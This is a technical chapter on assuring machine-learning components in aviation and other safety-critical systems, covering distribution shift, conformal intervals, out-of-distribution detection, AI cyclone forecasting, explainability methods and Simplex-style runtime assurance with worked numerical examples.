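One physical change can cause several shifts. If a new temperature sensor reads five degrees too high, the same reading now corresponds to a different temperature, which is a concept shift.

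### Repairing the intervals

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift. It weights each calibration error by the new frequency of its input divided by the old one, then sets the interval's half-width to the error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. Suppose errors are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in clear air and from 0 to 2 in haze, and haze rises from 20% to 60% of cases. The original half-width of 1 now covers 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70% of cases. Clear cases get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and hazy ones 0.6/0.2 = 3, which increases the half-width to 1.67 and restores 90% coverage.

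The method requires the ratio of new to old frequencies, and the errors for a given input must stay the same. It cannot correct for fog if the calibration data contain none. Weighting also makes the data less informative. Here, 99 weighted errors provide about as much information as 50 unweighted ones.

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no description of the shift, but it does need the true answer soon after each prediction. It adjusts the target error rate α after each case:

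new αₜ = old αₜ + γ(0.1 − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits balance one miss, so coverage approaches 90% for any sequence of data. With this γ and a starting αₜ of 0.1, average coverage is guaranteed to be within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 0.91 points after 10,000.

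The method's average coverage is a poor guide to its coverage in any particular hour. If errors double and the calibration set still contains only old errors below 1, the method can reach its average only by making some intervals infinitely wide. Engineers therefore have to add new errors to the calibration set as they arrive. The approach suits weather forecasts, where the outcome is known within days, better than an aircraft detector.

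### Repairing the model

Label shift is simple to correct if the detector's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. Suppose the ice detector's rates are 90% and 5%, and it raises an alarm in 22% of hours at the new site. Ice must then be present in (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 20% of hours. Engineers can use this figure to recalculate the probabilities without labelling any new data.

Robust training prepares for a shift by minimizing the average loss under the worst of a set of possible distributions that engineers specify. For example, the pedestrian detector's miss rate rises from 0.29% with 10% fog to 0.86% with 40% fog. An alternative detector that misses 0.4% of people on clear days and 0.8% in fog would miss at most 0.56% across that range, so robust training would select it. With 10% fog, however, it misses 0.44%, more than the original. The National Academies committee warns that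 a single robust model can be so conservative that it performs poorly, and suggests research on mixing several models or switching between them as conditions change.

Domain adaptation uses data from the new conditions, often without labels. A common technique trains the network so that its internal features have the same distribution in old and new data. This can remove the effect of a grainier sensor, but it assumes that each class is as common in the new data as in the old. If 50% of the old tiles contain aircraft and only 10% of the new ones do, a perfect match makes the network classify 50% of the new tiles as containing aircraft, and at least 40% of its answers are wrong. Labelled data from the new domain avoid this problem and are the only safe way to correct for a concept shift. Both approaches change the model, so it needs to be tested again.

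### Out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag inputs unlike the training data so that the system can fall back on something else. It may use the network's own confidence, the distance to the training examples or the disagreement within an ensemble. Cima and colleagues consider such a check a prerequisite for any performance guarantee on new data.

A detector's threshold sets the balance between false alarms and missed unfamiliar inputs. Researchers often compare detectors at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. For a camera that takes one image a second, this would mean 180 false alarms an hour. To limit false alarms to one every ten hours, the detector would have to accept all but one in 36,000 familiar images, and it would then also accept many more unfamiliar ones.

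Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when they resemble familiar ones. The benchmark OpenOOD v1.5 (2023) tested a network trained on 1,000 kinds of object with photographs of similar objects of other kinds. A threshold on the network's confidence that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted about two-thirds of the unfamiliar ones. The DLR density method for the collision adviser had the opposite problem, accepting few excluded states but rejecting many valid ones.

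Better engineering cannot remove every such error. Any detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs will raise no alarm if a new environment produces only inputs from the region it accepts, even though the distribution has changed. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can learn out-of-distribution detection in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and that learning it can also be impossible without overlap. It becomes learnable under extra conditions on the data and the model. Engineers therefore have to specify which kinds of unfamiliar input a detector should catch and test it on those.

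Alarms and errors can also occur separately. The detector may handle an odd-looking cloud well, while the worn bearing causes wrong answers on ordinary inputs. A later section covers how the system should respond to an alarm.

### Tropical cyclones without the strongest storms

Weather models are unusually good for testing these ideas because forecasters can check their predictions within days. A cyclone forecast includes the storm's track, which depends mainly on large-scale winds, and its intensity, which also depends on small-scale processes near the core.

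In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model could learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and then feeds each prediction back in as the next input. The training data were reconstructions of the weather from 1979 to 2015. The team removed every snapshot in which surface pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 storm in these data. This took out a quarter of the snapshots. Other versions lost the same number of snapshots at random, or only those with strong storms in one ocean basin. The team trained five networks on each of the five datasets and tested them on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023:

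| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of snapshots, none with strong storms | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms worldwide | Far too weak |
| Category 3–5 storms in one basin | In that basin, much better than after worldwide removal |

The random removal rules out the smaller dataset as the cause. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the networks trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken.

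For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran 255 forecasts with each version of the model, starting each of five networks from 51 slightly different states. Almost all the forecasts from the full version reached Category 5 pressure. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee first weakened and then stayed well short of Category 5. As in the bracket example, but now in a real model, the ensemble gave no sign of the error because all its networks had the same gap in their data.

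Average scores did not reveal the gap either, because all versions did about equally well on global weather, weaker storms and cyclone tracks. A simple range check on pressure would have failed too, because the training data still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's. Those storms have different dynamics and did not help the network, but strong tropical storms from another basin did, so the network needed examples with similar physics.

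The experiment gives strong evidence about FourCastNet because the versions differed only in their training data. Sun and colleagues expect other models to have the same weakness, but they tested only one model and one type of extreme weather.

### Newer models and record-breaking weather

A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models beat AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Several later papers dispute the general conclusion. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI models in that study each gave a single forecast, close to the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, a perfect forecast of the average is 38°C. If the record is 40°C, the temperature on days when the record is broken averages about 41°C, so a study of only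 those days will find the perfect forecast about three degrees too cold.

Van Velthoven and colleagues instead compared four AI ensembles with the main European physics-based ensemble on all days, so that false alarms counted too. The AI ensembles forecast record heat and cold over land in 2022 better at almost every lead time. For wind, their advantage shrank for the most extreme records and the longest forecasts. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) also found that AI models forecast record heat better, and confirmed the result with weather-station measurements.

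The choice of score can reverse a ranking of models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the physics-based model tended to win on scores that covered only observed extremes, while AI models generally won on scores that also penalize false alarms. The AI models missed more extremes and the physics-based model raised more false alarms, but most of the difference came from poor calibration. Zhang, the paper's second author, also led the disputed study.

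This does not undermine the FourCastNet experiment, which compared versions of one model on the same storms. A local heat record may also be an easier test than a storm stronger than any in the training data, because the same temperature may be ordinary elsewhere.

Google DeepMind addressed the shortage of strong storms by training a model on global weather data together with records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). The global data have a grid spacing of about 28 km and underestimate peak winds, so a model trained on them alone underestimates them too. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the new model's average five-day track error was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European physics-based ensemble.

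Alet and colleagues check calibration by dividing the spread of the ensemble by its typical error, a ratio that should be close to 1. The ratio was close to 1 for tracks at most lead times, but the intensity forecasts were slightly overconfident. The model can produce 1,000 scenarios instead of the usual 50. An outcome with a probability of 0.1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 scenarios, but only a 5% chance among 50.

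The paper presents these results as a challenge to the view that machine learning handles extremes poorly, but they are consistent with Sun and colleagues' findings because DeepMind's training data included strong storms. In an independent benchmark, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested a related DeepMind model trained only on global weather data, without the cyclone records. Its track forecasts were better than the European ensemble's for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds.

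### The 2026 hurricane season

DeepMind's cyclone model then beat the official track forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Up to September 6, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). In October, it was still ahead in preliminary figures (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). Three days before Hurricane Isaias reached Florida, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The European and American physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day late.

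These were real forecasts of storms that formed after the model was trained, so leakage cannot explain the result. The result is strong evidence that the model predicts tracks better than the previous methods. Little of that evidence came from the Atlantic, where NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms and only one hurricane. Successive forecasts of one storm also tend to share errors, as successive images of one aircraft do, so the number of storms matters more than the number of forecasts.

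The season did not repeat Sun and colleagues' test, because even Polo, one of three Category 5 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific, was within the range of past storms. Polo's central pressure fell to 892 hectopascals, but WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) notes that Hurricane Patricia was stronger in 2015.

A model can forecast storm tracks well on average and still fail on rare cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, predicted typhoon tracks more accurately than physics-based models overall, but less accurately when typhoons turned suddenly. Newer models may predict these turns better. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the Hurricane Center's operations chief, said that AI models seem good at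 quickly predicting shifts in complex steering winds.

Brown also warned that individual models can change their forecasts wildly from one run to the next. Because evacuation decisions depend on official forecasts, forecasters give up some accuracy to keep them steady. The forecasters also use DeepMind's model as one of their sources, so the comparison is not between independent methods. Alet and colleagues found that adding the model to an average of existing track models cut the error by 28%, partly because its mistakes differ from theirs.

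In 2026, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast on intensity, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. The European centre's own AI model underestimated intensity so badly that its forecasts were less accurate than historical averages. In August, the centre introduced a correction that reduced the error by a factor of three on storms from 2025. Lowry reports that the correction so far covers only the single forecast, not the ensemble that forecasters rely on.

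## Explaining what the model does

An uncertainty interval shows how far a predicted stress may be off, but not which features of the bracket led to the prediction. Several people may need that second kind of information, and an explanation that helps one of them can be useless to another. For the aircraft detector, they might ask:

| Person | Question | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the network miss white gliders over snow? | Weeks |
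| Assessor | Does it respond to the aircraft, or to something that accompanied aircraft in the training images? | Months |
| Pilot | Is this alert real, and where should I look? | Seconds |
| Accident investigator | What did the network receive and report, and what did the pilot see? | Months |

All numbers below are invented except those from named studies.

### EASA's two kinds of explainability

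EASA distinguishes the same four groups in its March 2024 guidance. Its full definition of explainability adds that the information should have the right level of detail and arrive at the right time. Development explainability serves developers, assessors and investigators, who want to see inside the model. It should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal any remaining bias and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour. Operational explainability serves pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who must judge whether an output suits their task.

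How much explanation a pilot needs depends on how far the system changes the pilot's work. EASA gives visual traffic detection as an example of its lowest level of assistance, 1A, and asks for no explanation beyond what the existing rules for cockpit displays require. A system that recommends a diversion is at level 1B and needs to provide an explanation, for instance by showing its goal and the weight it gave each factor. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when time is critical, as it is for a pilot with 15 seconds to find an intruder and turn. Pilots then rely on what they learned about the system in training.

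EASA also wants each explanation to be valid, but it suggests no way to show this. It does suggest ways to make explanations understandable, relevant, suitably detailed and timely. In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a draft successor to this guidance, which extends it to more techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

EASA considers it impractical to explain a model without evidence of its performance. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), from German companies and researchers, likewise assumes that a system must be safe before it is explained. It also treats how people understand explanations as a separate research problem.

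### Saliency maps

A saliency map shades each pixel of an image by its effect on the network's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

mᵢ = |∂s/∂xᵢ|

Here s is the score for "aircraft" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A high value means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score. It does not mean that the pixel is the reason the score is high. Take a score with one input,

s = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

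which rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map is blank, although setting x to 0 would cut the score from 1 to 0. A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient on the way from 0 to 2, which gives 0.5, and multiplies it by the change in x. The result is 1, the full difference in score.

Even a good saliency map shows only which parts of an image the network is sensitive to. If the map highlights a glider's wing, the network may be responding to the wing's shape, its brightness or an artefact of image compression along its edge.

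### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are input features and the payoff is the difference between a prediction and a reference value. Suppose the surrogate makes these predictions for an ordinary bracket and three variants:

| Wall | Bend | Predicted stress (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 200 |
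| Thin | Ordinary | 240 |
| Ordinary | Sharp | 220 |
| Thin | Sharp | 290 |

Thinning the wall adds 40 megapascals if the designer does it first and 70 if the bend is already sharp. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

wall: (40 + 70)/2 = 55

bend: (20 + 50)/2 = 35

The two Shapley values add up to 90, the difference between 290 and 200. But the full simulation gives 330 megapascals for the bracket with the thin wall and sharp bend, which won the search. The Shapley values account for all of the model's prediction but don't show that it is 40 megapascals too low.

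The values also depend on the reference. If the ordinary bracket already had the thin wall, the wall would score 0 and the bend 50. Six features give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and a computer can quickly evaluate them all. For an image, software has to group pixels into patches and evaluate only a sample of the combinations, so the values are estimates.

### Counterfactuals and training examples

A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would change the output. If a design tool rejects a bracket because its predicted stress is 310 megapascals, a counterfactual might show that making a wall 0.2 mm thicker would lower the prediction to 299, which gives the designer a change to make. Counterfactuals work less well for images, because the smallest change is usually too small to see, like the one that made AlexNet classify a school bus as an ostrich. Developers therefore have to restrict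 the search to realistic changes, such as more haze.

A counterfactual shows how the model's prediction would change if an input changed, not how the real system would respond. The pump-flow model may predict more flow when motor current rises, even when the extra current only reflects a worn bearing.

Another approach traces an output back to the training data. Suppose a model predicts the average of five readings: 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20. It predicts 12, and without the last reading it would predict 10, so that reading has an influence of 2. Retraining a large network once for every image left out would take too much computation, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect from the slope and curvature of the loss. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that these estimates are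 often wrong for deep networks. They can still provide a shortlist of images for a person to inspect. If the detector misses a glider, the most influential training images may include some in which annotators overlooked one.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that guarantees the output whatever values the other inputs take, and from which nothing can be dropped. Consider a model that sets the speed of a cooling pump:

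| Mode | Tank | Pump speed |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Hot or cold | 10% |
| Normal | Hot | 40% |
| Normal | Cold | 0% |

The pump is in maintenance mode, the tank is cold and the speed is 10%. In maintenance mode, the speed stays at 10% whatever the tank's temperature, so the temperature isn't needed to explain the speed. The mode is needed, because the speed could be 0% if the mode changed. The sufficient reason for the 10% speed is therefore "maintenance mode".

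For a neural network, each of these steps needs a proof from a verifier. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2023) work through an image this way pixel by pixel, and they tested the method on images that included pictures from a taxiing aircraft. Their guarantee covers only changes up to a chosen size ε. The method is also slow. At one second per pixel, explaining the result for a single tile of 262,144 pixels would take three days, even if verifiers could handle the detector's network.

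### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation. For the simplest bracket, a flat plate clamped at one end, textbook theory gives the peak stress as

σ = 6FL / (bt²)

for a load F at distance L from the clamp, width b and thickness t. With 400 newtons, 50 mm, 25 mm and 4 mm, that is 300 megapascals. Symbolic regression is a search for such formulas in data. A program combines and alters expressions and keeps those that fit well for their length. An engineer who gets this formula back can check its units, see that halving the thickness quadruples the stress, and notice that no term represents a hole or buckling. A neural network trained on the same plates would have the same gap, but nobody could see it by reading the weights.

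For systems that change over time, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016) introduced a faster method in *Discovering governing equations from data by sparse identification of nonlinear dynamical systems*. The engineer lists candidate terms, fits them all at once, deletes those with small coefficients and fits the rest again. For a part that cools in a room at 20°C, the candidates might be 1, T and T², and the method should end with

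dT/dt = 4 − 0.2T,

in degrees per minute. The deletion step needs care. A coefficient of 0.0003 for T² looks negligible, but at 100°C that term contributes 3 degrees per minute. Engineers should therefore scale the terms to similar sizes first.

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) notes that such methods increasingly supply equations for effects too small for a simulation's grid. It also points out that relationships learned from data may not be causal. A short equation can contain a non-causal relationship as easily as a network can. The paper's 16 recommendations include explaining how a model produces its predictions and comparing it with alternatives. A fitted formula is an obvious alternative to try for the six-input surrogate, but not for the detector, because nobody knows a short formula that recognises an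 aircraft from its pixels.

### Testing an explanation

A saliency map that outlines the object is weak evidence of what a network has learned, because an edge detector would outline the object too, yet people tend to accept such maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them. An explanation of what a network has learned should change greatly in both cases. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which shades whole regions, passed. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, gave almost the same picture even with the upper layers randomised.

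Passing a randomization-based sanity check is weak evidence that an explanation method is right, although the checks can rule a method out. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that explanation maps with no information in them can score well.

Shapley values fail in another way, which the pump model illustrates. Assume that both modes and both temperatures are equally likely. The average speed is then (10 + 10 + 40 + 0)/4 = 15%. Knowing only that the pump is in maintenance mode gives 10%, knowing only that the tank is cold gives (10 + 0)/2 = 5%, and knowing both gives 10%. The Shapley values are

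mode: [(10 − 15) + (10 − 5)]/2 = 0

temperature: [(5 − 15) + (10 − 10)]/2 = −5

The mode alone sets the pump's speed but scores zero, while the temperature, which has no effect in maintenance mode, is assigned the whole difference. An engineer who used these values to find out why the pump runs at 10% would inspect the temperature sensor.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) report such cases in *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability*, where they count a feature as relevant if it belongs to some sufficient reason. The Shapley values are calculated correctly in every case. They measure how each piece of information shifts the average prediction, and a cold tank does lower the average. The mistake is reading them as a ranking of what determined this output. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) redefines the payoff so that the known failures disappear.

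Fault diagnosis allows a stricter test, because physics often determines what the right explanation is. When a bearing's outer ring cracks, each passing ball causes a small impact. With nine balls, a shaft that turns 30 times a second and balls one-fifth as wide as the circle they run on, there are 9/2 × 30 × (1 − 0.2) = 108 impacts a second. If a network diagnoses the crack for the right reason, removing that rhythm from the recording should make the diagnosis disappear, while removing a different rhythm should not. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) built an explanation method around bearing experts' knowledge. The method predicted how well each of several accurate networks would generalise. Such a prediction is more useful than an attractive heat map because engineers can test it by measurement.

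### Finding a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with it, such as snow in photographs of bears. Researchers have used explanations to find real shortcuts. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that did well on test photographs of horses. The heat maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier reported a horse.

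The heat maps suggested that the network was relying on the tags, and editing the pictures proved it. The test set could not have revealed this fault because its pictures had the same tags. A team can run a similar experiment on the aircraft detector by painting the aircraft out of 500 images in which the network detected it. If the network still detects an aircraft in 120 of them, up to 24% of its detections may depend on the background. The team also has to paint out patches of empty sky to check whether the editing itself leaves traces that the network mistakes for an aircraft.

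Lapuschkin and colleagues could recognise the tag as soon as they saw it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case, where the person reading the explanation does not know what to look for. They trained networks to rely on planted cues and checked whether explanations would reveal them. The methods mostly failed, especially for cues with no clear location, such as a blurred background, and some pointed to a cue that the network did not use. An assessor should therefore not accept a set of clean heat maps as evidence that a model has no shortcuts. Tests on data from other places, cameras and seasons are better evidence.

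### Effects on people's decisions

An explanation can be correct and still fail to help the person who receives it. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases:

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy (baseline 73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
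| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps, which should have exposed the biased model, recovered only about two of the eleven points lost because of it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when people judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. Readable models don't solve this problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how it worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because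 they had too much to take in.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) used mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* to show that people rely less on wrong answers when the explanation makes checking much easier than solving the task themselves. By that standard, the best explanation for a pilot is the position of the traffic on the display, because the pilot can confirm it by glancing in that direction. A heat map of the pixels would be less useful because it would take longer to read than looking out of the window.

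None of these experiments involved pilots or decisions made within a few seconds, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. Whatever their size, the system can explain only what it reports, so it gives no explanation when the detector misses an aircraft, which is the hazardous failure.

### The dispute over black-box models

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a December 2025 position paper from the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), calls a system unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or trace its inputs, processing and decisions. The associations argue that safety-critical AI should meet the same standards as everything else on an aircraft, and that pilots who remain responsible for the outcome need a matching degree of control and understanding. In Halldale's *Navigating the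 Runway*, the ECA also called interpretability essential throughout a system's life.

There is a serious engineering argument for this position. Because testing cannot establish the lowest failure rates, confidence in conventional software rests partly on engineers who can read the code and work out what it will do in untested conditions. Engineers cannot read a neural network in this way, so they lose that source of confidence.

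The argument against banning neural networks whose reasoning cannot be traced is that no current explanation method makes it traceable. An engineer cannot use a heat map from one flight to predict what the network will do on the next. A ban would therefore remove the detector without making anything clearer, and leave pilots to find gliders and birds by eye. Nobody can trace how a pilot recognises a glider either, and authorities license pilots on their performance. EASA's guidance mentions the idea of licensing an AI-based agent. The comparison with pilots is limited, because examiners have long experience of how human pilots fail and very little of how networks do.

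Those who would accept an opaque model point to measured performance and protective design. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Similarly, a team can test whether the detector stays within its budget of one miss in a thousand encounters without explaining how it works. Regulators allow for this view. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that European guidance calls for additional safety measures when a model cannot be fully understood, and that the FAA wants people to be able to understand or oversee the model's decisions. EASA suggests monitoring the output and switching to a conventional backup. It allows such measures to compensate for gaps in explanation and in the evidence about learning, but not in the safety assessment.

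Critics can answer that the test data may contain the same shortcuts as the training data. A backup system also needs a signal to take over, and it gets none when the model misses something without raising an alert. The pilot is not a dependable safeguard either. EASA (2026) warned aviation authorities in September that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

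Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Engineers can trace every multiplication in a fixed network but cannot say what the steps mean. A network such as PilotEye's could therefore satisfy ECA and IFALPA if they ask only for traceability, but no current image network could if they ask for reasons. They also want a stated level of confidence, a way for the pilot to override the system, and a reliable record of what it displayed, none of which requires a readable model. Their rule that a system should offer options and never a fixed outcome suits a system that advises on cruising altitude better than one that issues traffic alerts.

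The pilots' case is strongest where a readable model could do the job. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities. An engineer who chooses a network for the bracket surrogate should have to show that a formula did worse. The case is weaker for camera images, because no readable model is similarly accurate. Measured performance with protective design can be enough for those, but only if the required failure rate is high enough to verify by testing. EASA's initial refusal to accept learned components at design assurance levels A and B excludes the functions that need much lower failure rates, and better heat maps would not justify lifting it.

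## Designing the system to withstand model errors and hardware faults

Engineers who accept a neural network they cannot interpret have to design the rest of the system so that the network's errors do little harm. The main method is runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the system and switches control to a simpler one when the network malfunctions. The design also has to tolerate processor errors, because a single memory fault can make even a well-trained network fail during operation. The numbers below are invented unless they come from a named study.

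### Monitor, switch and fallback

In 1998, Seto, Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture, which let engineers try out new controllers on running equipment. It has four parts:

- The learned component does the job in normal operation.
- A runtime monitor checks whether the system is still in a state from which it can recover.
- A fallback performs a simpler version of the job, such as braking to a stop.
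- A switch passes control to the fallback when the monitor raises an alarm.

ASTM's standard F3269 (2021) applies this design to aircraft, and its appendices include a machine-learning autopilot. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the design assurance level the function requires. If steering on a runway is a level A function, all three need level A evidence, but the network doesn't.

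The standard also allows the learned component to operate only at points where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the system safe. If a hangar blocks the GPS signal that the monitor needs, the team has to add another monitor or keep the network from steering beside the hangar.

A monitor can help even if the only fallback is the pilot looking for traffic. Cima and colleagues grade a loss of traffic detection as less severe when the system reports it. However, a monitor can report a missed aircraft only if it has another way to find that aircraft. Collins Aerospace asks whether monitors and fallbacks can be simpler to verify than the network. They often can for a controller, because the monitor only has to measure position and speed, but a detector's monitor may have to solve the same perception problem as the network.

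### Setting the switching boundary

Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a runway and the fallback is to brake. The aircraft may stray at most 10 m from the centreline. At speed v, with a total delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, it stops after

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A monitor meant to keep an aircraft within 10 m of the centreline has to act before the aircraft reaches that limit, because the aircraft can keep drifting while it stops. At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the aircraft takes 5 + 20 = 25 m to stop. If it drifts 1 m sideways for every 5 m it travels, it strays another 5 m in that distance. With 1 m allowed for error in the measured position, the monitor has to act when the aircraft is 10 − 5 − 1 = 4 m off the centreline. At 5 m/s, the aircraft stops in 7.5 m and drifts only 1.5 m, so the monitor can wait until it is 10 − 1.5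 − 1 = 7.5 m off.

Many systems have no safe way to stop. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. Their fallback is a simple controller that can steady the rod only if it isn't tilted too far or moving too fast. The states from which a controller can recover are called its region of attraction. Nobody can calculate this region exactly for the rod, so the team fitted an ellipsoid inside it and reduced the rod's state to one number:

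index = xᵀPx

Here x contains two angles and two speeds, and the matrix P weights them. The index is 0 when the rod stands still and upright, and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only after the index falls below 0.1. This gap prevents chattering, in which control switches rapidly between the network and the fallback.

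One bad command could carry the rod out of the recoverable region before the next check. The monitor should therefore test the predicted next state, as Nesti and colleagues acknowledge. They left out the prediction to save computing time, relying on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recoverable region, and saw no failure in their experiments. This is reasonable for a laboratory rod, but a safety case would need a proof that the margin is large enough.

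The monitor also switches if the network's answer arrives late. It runs every 2 milliseconds, and software that divides one chip into two virtual machines isolates it from the network. In 10,000 measurements, the network's slowest response took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond limit.

If engineers underestimate the recoverable region, the system switches to the fallback controller too early and uses the network less than it safely could. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this loss by certifying several fallback controllers in advance for different conditions. During operation, the monitor assembles the region that fits the current conditions and picks a suitable fallback. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The safety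 case must be based on the worst-case time, which is less than 10% of the control period.

### Filters, blending and prediction

Jäger and colleagues compare Simplex with three alternatives:

| Design | Action near the boundary | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Hands control to the fallback | A cautious boundary causes early switches |
| Safety filter | Changes the network's command as little as possible | May have to solve a hard optimization problem in every cycle, and can chatter |
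| Blending | Mixes the two commands, with more weight on the fallback near the boundary | The mixture is hard to prove safe |
| Online reachability | Calculates every state the system could soon reach, and switches if any is unsafe | Calculation may not finish in time |

Blending the network's commands with the fallback's gives smoother control, but a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, an equal blend sends the vehicle straight into it.

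### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the runway monitor checks the aircraft's position ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. A ten-minute taxi run involves 6,000 checks, so about 6% of runs include a needless stop, possibly on an active runway. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 runs, there are about 600 false stops for every necessary one.

The team could require three alarms in a row before the system brakes. This adds 0.2 seconds of delay, during which the aircraft travels 2 m and drifts 0.4 m, so the boundary has to move in from 4 m to 3.6 m. Requiring three alarms also helps less than it would if the alarms were independent, because a bad position estimate usually lasts for several checks.

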